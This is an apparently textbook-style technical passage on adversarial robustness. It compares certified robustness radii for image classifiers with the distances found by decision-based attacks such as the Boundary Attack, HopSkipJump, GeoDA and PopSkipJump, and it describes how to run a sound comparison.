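Cohen and colleagues describe their bound as tight because, for any perturbation longer than R, g's output changes for some base classifier with the same vote shares. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For a linear base classifier, the bound is exact. The linear classifier with a score of 20 and a slope of 5 has a true distance of 4 to the boundary. With σ = 2, that is two standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2 and R = 2 × 2 = 4.

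Neural networks are not linear, and a nonlinear classifier can have the same vote shares at x even if the majority vote changes only at a much larger distance. Suppose that f gives class A inside a large ball centred on x and class B outside it, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 0.5. The squared length of the noise averages 768 and is below 814 in 99 percent of cases. If the ball's squared radius is 814, then pA = 0.99 and the certified radius is again 1.16. Moving the input from x to x + δ raises the average squared distance of the noisy copies from the centre by only ‖δ‖², so the vote is not tied until ‖δ‖² is about 46, at a distance of 6.8.

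The certified radius of this smoothed classifier is therefore too small by a factor of nearly six, even though the formula is the best possible for the information it uses. Even with a perfect attack, the gap ratio would be nearly six, entirely because the bound is loose.

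## How boundary attacks measure the distance to a wrong answer

The distance a boundary attack finds equals the minimal adversarial distance only if the attack has found the nearest misclassified input. How close the attack gets depends on how many labels it collects, where it starts, the shape of the decision boundary, and whether the classifier always gives the same input the same label.

### The Boundary Attack

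The Boundary Attack starts from an input far from the original, with an answer that would be wrong for the original, and works back towards the original. Most attacks instead start at the original and change it until the answer is wrong. In an untargeted attack on an image classifier, any wrong label will do, so the Boundary Attack draws random pixel values until the classifier's label differs from the original's. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, so it starts from an image that already has that label.

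From this starting point, the attack draws a random direction and takes a step whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original. It then projects the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current point. This sideways step changes the direction of the perturbation but not its size. If the answer is still wrong, the attack moves a small fraction ε of the distance towards the original and queries the classifier again. It rejects any point where the classifier gives the right answer, and draws a new direction. Every point it keeps is an adversarial example, and the distance never grows, so whenever we stop, the current distance is an upper limit on the minimal adversarial distance.

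The linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 shows how one round works. The input (3, 4) is 4 away from the boundary, and an attack that is 25 degrees off the best direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 4.41. A sideways step of 5 degrees towards the best direction gives a score of −0.74, so the answer is still wrong. The same step in the opposite direction gives +0.89, so the attack rejects it. After the successful step, the attack moves 3 percent closer to the original input, which reduces the distance to 4.28 and gives a score of −0.11. Moving 5 percent closer would have crossed back over the boundary.

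Brendel and colleagues adjust both step sizes during the search. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should end on the wrong-answer side. A much lower share means the boundary bends within that length, so the attack reduces the sideways step size, δ. If the share is close to half or higher, the attack increases δ. It adjusts ε, the size of the steps towards the original, in the same way, according to how often those steps succeed. The search has converged when ε has shrunk to almost zero.

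Random steps are inefficient when the input has many dimensions. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random step's length typically lies along any one useful direction. That is 1/28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 1/388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

### How it compared with gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three attacks that use gradients, and reported the median squared distance per pixel value. On MNIST, the median was 3.6 × 10⁻³ for the Boundary Attack and 2.2 × 10⁻³ for the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which uses an optimizer to search for the smallest perturbation. Multiplying by the 784 pixels in an image and taking the square root gives L2 distances of about 1.68 and 1.31 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The Boundary Attack's median was therefore at least 28 percent above the true median distance.

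On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with the Boundary Attack reaching 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ and Carlini and Wagner's attack 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.13 and 0.15 in L2. On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's median perturbations were 8 to 33 percent shorter than Carlini and Wagner's but 12 to 24 percent longer than DeepFool's. DeepFool is a gradient attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to where the boundary would then be.

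Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings, so it might have done better with tuning. Still, no attack was best everywhere, so a tester should run several and keep the shortest distance found for each image.

The Boundary Attack made up for its lack of information by making many more queries. On a ResNet-50, a common image network, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradients, and DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours.

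### HopSkipJump: learning from the rejected steps

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that leads back to the right answer. But a rejected step also shows on which side of the boundary a point lies, and Chen and colleagues use this information to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round of their attack, HopSkipJump, has three parts:

1. A binary search along the line from the current adversarial example to the original finds a point almost on the boundary.
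2. The attack adds many small random vectors to that point and queries the label of each result. It averages the vectors, reversing the sign of those that gave the right answer. The sideways parts mostly cancel, and what remains points roughly at right angles to the boundary, towards the wrong answers.
3. The attack steps in that direction. In round t, it first tries a step of the current distance divided by √t, and halves it until the answer is wrong. The next round then starts with a new binary search.

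How well the average points in the right direction depends on the number of labels. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, approximate the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction as

1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)),

where n is the number of labels and α measures how informative each label is. For reliable labels at a flat boundary, α² is 2/π, or about 0.64. With 100 labels for a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine is about 0.14, compared with about 0.02 for a single random direction. With 10,000 labels it is about 0.82. HopSkipJump starts with 100 labels per round and increases the number in proportion to √t, so its early directions are poor but still much better than random ones.

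This makes a large difference when queries are limited. The table shows the median L2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
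| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On MNIST, the two attacks reach almost the same distance. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving when Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries, so the 0.84 figure mainly reflects the query limit.

An attack that finds short perturbations sooner may not find the shortest ones in the end. In a test by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on a different MNIST network, the Boundary Attack's median distance was about a quarter shorter than HopSkipJump's, after roughly twice as many queries.

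HopSkipJump also has a version for L-infinity, which uses only the sign of each coordinate of the estimated direction. The Boundary Attack minimizes L2 distance, and Chen and colleagues found that it did not work for L-infinity. If the Boundary Attack failed to break an L-infinity certificate, that would therefore be very weak evidence that the certificate is correct.

Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges to a stationary point if it has the true gradient and the score is smooth enough. At a stationary point, the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. A boundary can have many such points, so the one the method reaches may not be the nearest.

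### When the search provably reaches the minimum

In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a stronger result for a similar attack. GeoDA also uses the labels of nearby random points to estimate the direction at right angles to the boundary. But it then returns to the original input and follows that direction until the answer changes. This gives a new boundary point, and the process repeats.

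Let r be the minimal adversarial distance in L2, and let R be the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it. The curvature κ is 1/R. By the theorem, if κr < 1 and the number of labels is unlimited, the attack distance converges to r, and the remaining error eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round.

Suppose that the wrong answers fill a ball of radius R, and the original lies outside it, at a distance r = 4 from its surface. If the current boundary point is a small distance s to one side of the nearest point, the direction estimated there is tilted by about s/R. Following this direction from the original, the attack lands about r·s/R to the other side of the nearest point. Each round therefore multiplies the sideways error by r/R, or κr, where κ = 1/R is the curvature of the boundary. For a ball of radius 10, the factor is 0.4 and the error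 soon disappears, but for a ball of radius 2, the error doubles each round until the attack misses the ball.

A tester can't rely on this theorem to show that an attack distance is exact. Someone who sees only labels knows neither κ nor r. Rahmati and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the boundaries of deep networks have low mean curvature near images, but such a boundary can still bend sharply in individual directions. The boundary of a ReLU network also has corners, where no ball fits on one of the two sides.

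The distance that a boundary attack returns is best treated as a local minimum, because the attack can miss the nearest boundary even when the boundaries are flat. Suppose that an input lies between two flat, parallel boundaries, 4 away from one and 5 away from the other. If the attack starts beyond the farther boundary, every direction it estimates points towards that boundary, and it returns 5.

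Using a limited number of queries also introduces a sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries per round. Errors in early rounds matter less because later rounds correct them. Rahmati and colleagues therefore derive that each round should get λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before, where λ is the factor by which the error shrinks. They chose λ = 0.6 after trying several values on ten images, so each round gets about 41 percent more queries.

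On 350 ImageNet images, GeoDA's median L2 distance was 11.76 after 1,000 queries, 3.35 after 5,000 and 1.06 after 20,000. HopSkipJump's distances were 14.56, 4.01 and 1.85. Restricting GeoDA's random vectors to smooth, low-frequency patterns lowered its distances to 8.16, 2.51 and 1.01, a large improvement at the two smaller query counts but a slight one at 20,000.

At the two larger budgets, the HopSkipJump distances here are about twice the 2.30 and 0.84 that Chen and colleagues reported, although both groups attacked a ResNet-50 with images of the same size. The groups used different images, and perhaps different trained weights or settings, so attack distances from different studies are a poor basis for ranking attacks or models.

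### White-box versions and the attacks of 2026

An attacker with full access to the model can follow the boundary using true gradients instead of estimated ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared their label-only attack with a version that uses true gradients and with two established gradient attacks. On 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, the label-only attack found adversarial examples about as close to the original images as the gradient attacks did. So with enough queries, an attack that sees only labels need not find much larger distances.

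Newer hard-label attacks mostly aim to succeed with fewer queries. One approach uses additional resources, such as a second network whose gradients guide the search. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses no second network and instead improves the start of targeted attacks. It considers perturbations that raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount r, so the attack has to choose a sign for each value and then make r small. Most choices of signs don't produce the target class at any value of r.

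GuidedRay takes its signs from the difference between the original image and an image of the desired class. On ImageNet, these signs reached the desired class 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for signs taken from an image of some other class. The attack varies its candidates by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to the reference image, and tests each candidate with one query. Once a candidate works, the attack flips blocks of signs and keeps the changes that reduce r.

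Yuan and colleagues measured how often each attack reached the desired class within a fixed L-infinity distance. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded for 81.0 percent of images, Bounce (another recent attack) for 69.5 percent and HopSkipJump for 51.8 percent. At 1,000 queries, GuidedRay reached 31.3 percent, and none of the other attacks exceeded 14.1 percent. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.2 and 5,000 queries, giving GuidedRay thirty reference images to start from instead of one raised its success rate against the same model from 40.2 to 77.4 percent.

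These success rates suit a test of a fixed certified radius, which checks whether any wrong answer lies inside that radius. But the attack stops once it is within the limit, so it doesn't measure the minimal adversarial distance. It can also miss perturbations that change some pixels less than others. The smallest L-infinity perturbation changes every value equally for a linear classifier with no zero weights, but this isn't guaranteed for a network.

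### Where the search stops short

Stopping an attack early is the easiest way to get a distance that is too large. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 2.34 after 5,000 queries, while HopSkipJump's was 0.13 after 20,000. If the network had a certified radius of 0.1, the first median would give a gap ratio of about 23, which would suggest a very loose bound, and the second would give about 1.3, which would suggest a fairly tight one.

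More queries don't help if the search has converged to a minimum that isn't the closest wrong answer. Brendel and colleagues ran their attack ten times on one image, and it converged to two different minima. Both were at similar distances from the image, so it mattered little which one the attack found, but a single image is weak evidence that this is typical.

Targeted attacks depend more on where they start. Chen and colleagues start theirs from an arbitrary image of the desired class and warn that this may trap the attack in a bad local minimum. On ImageNet, targeted HopSkipJump had a median distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, whereas Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack averaged 0.96. The query limit and poor starting points may both have contributed to this gap, but their effects can't be separated from these results.

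Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, give an example of how much the choice of attack can matter. They trained networks to minimize the 01 loss, which counts mistakes. This loss has no useful gradient, so they adjusted the weights by trial and error. They compared the result with an ordinary network and a binarized one, whose weights can take only two values. All three distinguished between two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the shortest L2 distances found over ten starts for a single test image.

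| | Binarized network | Ordinary network | 01-loss network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.72 | 1.33 | 10.58 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.82 | 0.44 | 2.21 |

The Boundary Attack's distances are 3.0 to 4.8 times HopSkipJump's on the same model and image. Any gap ratio calculated from them would differ by the same factor, even though the bound is unchanged. The apparent advantage of the 01-loss network over the ordinary one also shrinks from a factor of 8 to 5.

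Xue and colleagues stopped both attacks after 100 iterations to save computing time, but equal iteration counts clearly don't give the two attacks the same number of labels. With Chen and colleagues' settings, 100 iterations of HopSkipJump use about 67,000 labels to estimate directions. The Boundary Attack, as Brendel and colleagues describe it, uses one or two labels per step, or 100 to 200 for 100 steps, though software packages may implement the steps of either attack differently. Xue and colleagues also repeated the attacks on one image with limits of 10 and 500 iterations, and report that the relative distances of the ordinary and 01-loss networks stayed the same.

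Both attacks give the same order for the three networks, which is some evidence that the 01-loss network's boundary is farther away for this image. For three of four other images, HopSkipJump found a larger distance for the 01-loss network than for the ordinary network. For the fourth, it found a smaller distance (0.52 against 0.64).

Xue and colleagues also trained a substitute network to imitate each model, then tested the model on the substitute's adversarial examples. At a perturbation limit of 0.125, the 01-loss network classified about 40 percent of them correctly, while the other two models classified almost none correctly. However, the substitute was an ordinary network, so its adversarial examples may simply have transferred poorly to a network built and trained differently.

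### When the answers are random

The Boundary Attack relies on a point that was adversarial once staying adversarial. A classifier that adds random noise to its inputs or internal values breaks this assumption. To isolate the effect, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a fixed share of an ordinary MNIST network's answers with other labels chosen at random. The table shows median distances in the study's rescaled units, so only the ratios matter.

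| | No random answers | 5% random | 10% random | Queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, best of three votes | 0.49 | 15.60 | 15.90 | 82,716 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, best of three votes | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17,856 |

When one answer in twenty was random, the Boundary Attack's distance rose by a factor of 34, although the underlying network was the same. This is probably because a single false answer can make the attack accept a point on the wrong side of the boundary. After that, almost every true answer is a rejection, so the attack keeps shrinking its steps.

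Querying the model three times and taking the majority label didn't help the Boundary Attack. If each label is wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority can still be wrong about 0.7 percent of the time, which leaves many false acceptances over thousands of steps. HopSkipJump is less fragile because it averages many labels when it estimates a direction, but one wrong label can still cause an error in its binary search.

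Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran into the same problem with RobustNet, a defense that adds noise before every convolutional layer. Only about 20 percent of the starting points that the Boundary Attack had found were still adversarial when the main search began. This can happen because the attack keeps trying until it gets a wrong answer. If the classifier mislabels an image one time in five, the attack will soon accept that image, but the next query will probably return the right label.

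Dziedzic and Krishnan repeated the attack's starting step until every image in the batch had a wrong label, and then ran 25,000 iterations. The attack still failed to evade the defense. They attribute this to the attack following a boundary that changes at random. They note that testing each direction several times would partly solve the problem, but the attack already takes a lot of computation and would then take several times more.

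*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a certificate for its noise-based defense, an early form of randomized smoothing. With noise of standard deviation 0.7 on MNIST, the certificate guarantees at least 51 percent accuracy against any L2 perturbation smaller than 1.4. Li and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found it "not effective" against their models, but they included this result only as a sanity check.

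The failed attack is not evidence that the certified radius is right, or that the true distance is much larger. Li and colleagues saw a noticeable gap between the accuracy they could guarantee and the accuracy under all their attacks. They suggested that either the bound was loose or stronger attacks would narrow the gap. At least part of the gap came from the bound. If the top class gets 99 percent of the votes and the next class 1 percent, under noise of standard deviation 0.5, their formula gives a radius of about 0.95, while the later smoothing formula of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gives 1.16.

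Randomness in a classifier hinders the attack much less if the classifier returns the majority label from many random predictions. Chen and colleagues attacked a defense that does this by classifying random points around an MNIST image. After only 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded for 82 percent of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and for 93 percent within an L2 distance of 3. The researchers had to make the attack's binary search coarser because the majority label was still unreliable close to the boundary.

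### PopSkipJump: attacking a probability instead of a label

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers that give random answers. Their attack, PopSkipJump, treats the boundary as the place where the original class and its rival are equally likely. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, this is also where the majority vote over unlimited queries would change, so it is the boundary that a smoothing certificate describes.

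The new binary search assumes that the probability of the original class follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. The attack estimates the curve's centre, its steepness and the background rate of false answers, and updates all three estimates after each query. It then queries the point where the answer should be most informative. The search stops when ten more queries would save fewer than ten queries in the next part of the round.

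PopSkipJump next estimates the boundary's direction. It uses the cosine formula to calculate how many labels it needs to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a classifier without noise. For example, if noise reverses 5 percent of the labels on each side of a sharp boundary, α falls to 90 percent of its noise-free value, so the attack needs 1/0.9², or about 1.23, times as many labels. If the probability changes gradually, labels near the boundary are close to random and the attack needs many more.

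The random vectors also have to be longer. HopSkipJump uses vectors 1/d as long as the current distance, but the class probabilities hardly change over such a short length. PopSkipJump uses √d/100 of the distance, which is about 1,700 times longer for a CIFAR-10 image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked that longer vectors did not make HopSkipJump noticeably worse on ordinary networks. The boundary's curvature limits how long the vectors can be, because vectors that are too long reach parts of the boundary that face a different way.

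When 5 or 10 percent of the answers were random, the distances PopSkipJump found rose by less than 10 percent. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested it on networks that randomly switch off units, add noise to the input, or crop and resize the image. In each case, it found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same network without the randomness. They conclude that these defenses add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

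To score the attacks, the study used the true class probabilities to place each final point exactly on the boundary. A tester who sees only labels would have to query the final point many times to confirm that a wrong class has the majority. The conclusion also applies only to randomness added to existing networks. Training a network on noisy images can change where its boundary lies.

### Many queries or a distant boundary

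The randomized networks were harder to attack but not more robust. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million queries to find a perturbation of the usual size. An attack that stopped after a fixed number of queries would have given a larger distance, although the boundary had hardly moved.

Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network, meaning one trained on adversarial examples. Within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, the attack succeeded for only 11.0 percent of images after 50,000 queries. On a network with defensive distillation, it succeeded for 99 percent. A basic gradient attack succeeded for 7.4 percent of images on the adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues describe that network's 87.58 percent accuracy under HopSkipJump as close to what the best white-box attacks had achieved. These attacks use different information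 and fail for different reasons, so their similar results suggest that the boundary really was farther away for most images.

Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial Clarifai models, which recognized brands and celebrities, and found them harder to attack than the ImageNet networks. For some images, the squared distance per pixel was about 10⁻⁷, as on ImageNet, but for most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so those perturbations were 100 to 300 times longer. The boundaries may have been that far away, or the search may have stopped too early. The researchers couldn't check with a gradient attack because they had no access to the models' internals.

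Plotting the attack distance against the number of queries can help show whether the search has converged. HopSkipJump's median distance on MNIST fell from 2.46 to 1.67 and then to 1.48 as the query budget grew, so a larger budget would probably change little. On ImageNet, it fell from 2.30 to 0.84 with the last increase in budget, so the search was clearly unfinished. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, Yuan and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's success rate rose only from 0.9 to 1.2 percent between 500 and 5,000 queries, which looks like convergence. But GuidedRay's rose from 1.9 to 5.7 percent on the same network, so a flat curve may only mean that one attack is stuck.

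The number of queries matters for the security of an online service, because its operator can limit requests or look for long series of nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues suggest that returning "unknown" for uncertain inputs might also stop attacks that need labels from both sides of the boundary. These defenses don't protect a model once an attacker has a copy of its weights. The number of queries also doesn't affect whether a robustness bound is true, because the bound covers every perturbation inside the radius, however many queries it takes to find one.

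## Comparing attack distances with bounds on real classifiers

A tester who has a certified radius for every test input can estimate how far those radii fall below the true distances by attacking the same inputs and calculating a gap ratio for each one. The result will be misleading if the attacks are weak, if the attack and the bound use different norms or inputs, or if a single average hides large differences between inputs.

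### A sound comparison

The following procedure avoids most of these errors:

1. Use the same inputs, norm and pixel scale for the attack and the bound. Attack the classifier that the bound describes, in the form in which people will use it, including any rounding, preprocessing or voting.
2. Run several different kinds of attack on every input, from several starting points, and increase the number of steps until the distances stop falling.
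3. Check that each final input really gets a wrong answer, and keep the shortest distance that any attack found for that input.
4. Give misclassified inputs a distance of 0. If every attack on an input fails, record its distance as unknown or infinite.
5. Calculate the gap ratio input by input and report the full distribution, along with the number of inputs that have no certificate or that no attack broke.

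One attack at its default settings is rarely enough to test a defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined. One defense, a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions, had kept 48 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step gradient attack. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26 percent, running 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7 percent. Adding a gradient-based relative of the Boundary Attack reduced it to zero.

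Misclassified inputs get a distance of 0 because the attacker doesn't need to change them. If we left them out, a classifier could look more robust by getting the difficult inputs wrong. They belong in the distribution of distances but not the distribution of ratios, because they don't have a meaningful gap ratio.

Averages can also distort the comparison. Suppose three inputs have certified radii of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, and attack distances of 0.4, 2 and 6. The gap ratio is 4 for every input, but dividing the median attack distance by the mean radius gives 2/0.7, or about 2.9.

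### The ABS classifier and its bound

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) derived an L2 bound for a new classifier called ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), then tested the classifier with eight L2 attacks. ABS contains ten networks, one per digit, each trained to generate images of its digit from a code of eight numbers. To classify an image, ABS searches each network's codes for the one that best explains the image, then chooses the digit with the highest score.

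Let G_c(z) be the image that the network for class c generates from the code z. Apart from a constant C that is the same for every class, the score of class c is

ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ C − ½‖z‖² − ‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) ].

The last term penalizes a poor match between the generated image and x, and σ sets how heavily. The term ½‖z‖² penalizes unusual codes.

The bound follows from how fast these scores can change. For the correct class, let z* be the best code for the original image, and let a be the distance between that image and the one generated from z*. For a rival class, let d be the distance to the closest image its network can generate. A perturbation of length ε has two effects:

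- The correct class can keep its code z*, and its match can worsen only from a to a + ε. Its score is therefore at least C − ½‖z*‖² − (a + ε)²/(2σ²).
- The rival's closest match can improve only from d to d − ε, and its penalty for unusual codes cannot be less than zero. Its score is therefore at most C − (d − ε)²/(2σ²).

These are inequalities (6) and (7) in the paper, except that the printed version of (6) counts the constant twice. The answer cannot change as long as the first limit is above the second, which means that

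(d − ε)² − (a + ε)² > σ²‖z*‖².

The left side equals (d − a − 2ε)(d + a), so the certified radius for this rival is

r = (d − a)/2 − σ²‖z*‖² / (2(d + a)).

The radius for the image is the smallest such value over all nine rivals, or zero if that value is negative.

The paper's formula for the radius, equation (8), doesn't follow from the two inequalities. It has d where d² should be, lacks a factor of 2σ², and reverses the sign of one term, so it adds a distance to a log-probability. The average radii Schott and colleagues report are therefore valid only if their code used a correct formula.

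Even the correct formula can give quite a loose bound. Suppose that each class can generate only one image and that the code penalties are zero. Let the input be at (0, 0), the correct class's image at (0, 3) and the rival's at (4, 3), so that a = 3 and d = 5. The certified radius is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, but the boundary lies halfway between the two images, at a distance of 2 from the input. The bound is loose because it allows for a perturbation that moves the input directly away from the correct class's image and directly towards the rival's, which is impossible here because the images don't lie in opposite directions from the input. Schott and colleagues note that using the same perturbation for both limits might tighten the bound.

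The bound also assumes that the search has found the rival's closest image. If the search stops at a more distant one, d is too large and so is the certified radius. ABS tries 8,000 random codes per class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. In eight dimensions, a grid with just three values per dimension has about as many points. Schott and colleagues argue that the search is very accurate because the space is smooth and has few dimensions. Different random seeds changed the average bound by only about 0.005, but every run could still have missed the closest image, so the result is better described as an estimate of a bound than as a proven bound.

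### What the attacks on ABS found

Schott and colleagues also tested Binary ABS, which first sets pixels below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1. For comparison, they attacked an ordinary network, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples within an L-infinity distance of 0.3. The table shows median L2 distances, counting images misclassified before the attack as 0 and failed attacks as infinite.

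| | Ordinary network | Nearest neighbour | Madry model | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Latent Descent | – | – | – | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Shortest from all L2 attacks | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Mean certified radius | – | – | – | 0.601 | 0.690 |

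The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can. Latent Descent, which Schott and colleagues designed for ABS, moves the image in small steps towards the best image that a rival class can generate. It did worse than DeepFool on both versions of ABS, so an attack designed for a particular model isn't necessarily the strongest against it.

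For ABS, the Boundary Attack found a median L2 distance of 2.6, fairly close to the best attack result of 2.3. For Binary ABS, it found 6.0, while the best result was 1.3. Someone who used only the Boundary Attack would have concluded that Binary ABS was more than twice as robust as ABS, and that the bound for Binary ABS was about ten times too low. With all the attacks, ABS is clearly more robust in L2, and the attack distance is about 3.3 times the bound for ABS and 2.2 times the bound for Binary ABS. At an L2 distance of 1.5, Binary ABS kept 91 percent accuracy under the Boundary Attack but only 39 percent under all the attacks together.

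The binarization probably defeated the Boundary Attack. Suppose the wrong answer depends on ten pixels that are just past the 0.5 threshold. A small random step pushes each of them back with probability one half, so all ten stay past the threshold in only about one of every 1,000 steps. The attack then rejects nearly every step, even though much closer adversarial examples may exist. An ordinary network with the same binarization showed a similar pattern, with a median distance of 3.3 for the Boundary Attack and 0.9 for the best of all attacks.

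On the Madry model, the Boundary Attack found a median L2 distance of 1.4, whereas an earlier evaluation had reported more than 5. This is not far above the 1.1 for an ordinary network. DeepFool found a median of 9.0 with the model's own gradients and 5.1 with estimated ones. If somebody had falsely claimed a certified radius of 3 for a typical image, each of the gradient attacks alone would have seemed to support the claim.

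The Madry model was much more robust in L-infinity, the norm used in its training. Under all L-infinity attacks, it kept 88 percent accuracy at a distance of 0.3, compared with 77 percent for Binary ABS. But its median distance was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for Binary ABS, and Schott and colleagues note that a limit of 0.35 would have reversed the ranking. Accuracy at a single distance can therefore mislead, especially if it is the distance a model was trained for.

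### How much the ABS comparison can establish

The ratios of 3.3 and 2.2 are rough, because they divide a median attack distance by a mean bound. Schott and colleagues reported the mean to compare it with earlier work, in which an adversarially trained network had reached a mean L2 bound of 0.48. The distribution of ratios for individual images would have been more informative.

The paper also reports a median L-infinity bound of 0.06. Comparing it with the median attack distance of 0.23 for ABS would avoid mixing means and medians, but the printed derivation of this bound also has an error. The derivation should use the lowest score that the perturbation can give the correct class, but the terms it adds raise that score.

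The bound for Binary ABS needs an additional argument. The derivation above assumes that a small change to the image causes an equally small change in the distances to the generated images. Binarization breaks this assumption, because raising a pixel from 0.49 to 0.5 changes the binarized pixel from 0 to 1. Binary ABS also multiplies each class's score by its own factor, between 0.96 and 1.06, which the two inequalities don't include.

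The distances found by attacks may still be too large. ABS has no gradient that an attacker can compute directly, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage. They released the trained model so that others could attack it. The adversarial examples they found for ABS often look to people like something between two digits. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out closer adversarial examples that look like ordinary digits.

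Tramèr and colleagues found much stronger attacks on a related classifier that also uses generative networks. In the original evaluation, attacks failed on some MNIST images even at an L-infinity distance of 0.5. That should have been a warning, because a perturbation that large can turn every image the same shade of grey, making the digits indistinguishable. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms in the classifier's score made much difference, and attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5 percent on MNIST at a distance of 0.3. This attack doesn't carry over directly to ABS, which calculates its scores differently, but it shows that even a broad set of standard attacks can make this kind of model look much more robust than it is.

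It is also unclear whether the approach works for harder images. ABS classified 99 percent of MNIST digits correctly, but a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54 percent clean accuracy.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers, where the exact distance is known

To find out whether the bound or the attack causes a gap, one needs the exact distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute it efficiently for a classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training image.

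To get the label of a particular training image x_j, an attacker has to move the input closer to x_j than to any training image of the correct class. For each correct-class image, this means the input must be on x_j's side of the flat surface halfway between the two images. Finding the closest point to the original input that satisfies all these conditions is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved exactly in polynomial time. The minimal adversarial distance is the smallest distance found over all training images with a wrong label. For MNIST, there are about 54,000 such problems per input, but lower bounds that are quick to compute eliminate all but two or three of them.

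The same lower limits provide a certificate. The distance from an input x to the surface halfway between a correct image x_i and a wrong image x_j is

(‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖),

or zero if x is already closer to x_j. An attacker who wants the label of x_j has to cross all of these surfaces, and therefore has to go at least as far as the most distant one. The certified radius is the smallest such distance over all wrong images. In the example with images at (0, 3) and (4, 3), this formula gives 16/8 = 2, the exact distance. The ABS bound gives 1 because it divides by 2(d + a) = 16 instead.

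The table compares the certificate and several attacks with the exact distance. The figures are mean L2 distances over 100 correctly classified images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact distance | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Attack using the ten most promising quadratic programs | 1.491 | 1.128 |
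| Gradient attack on a smooth substitute | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight towards nearby images of other classes, best of ten | 1.755 | 1.413 |
| Straight towards the average image of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

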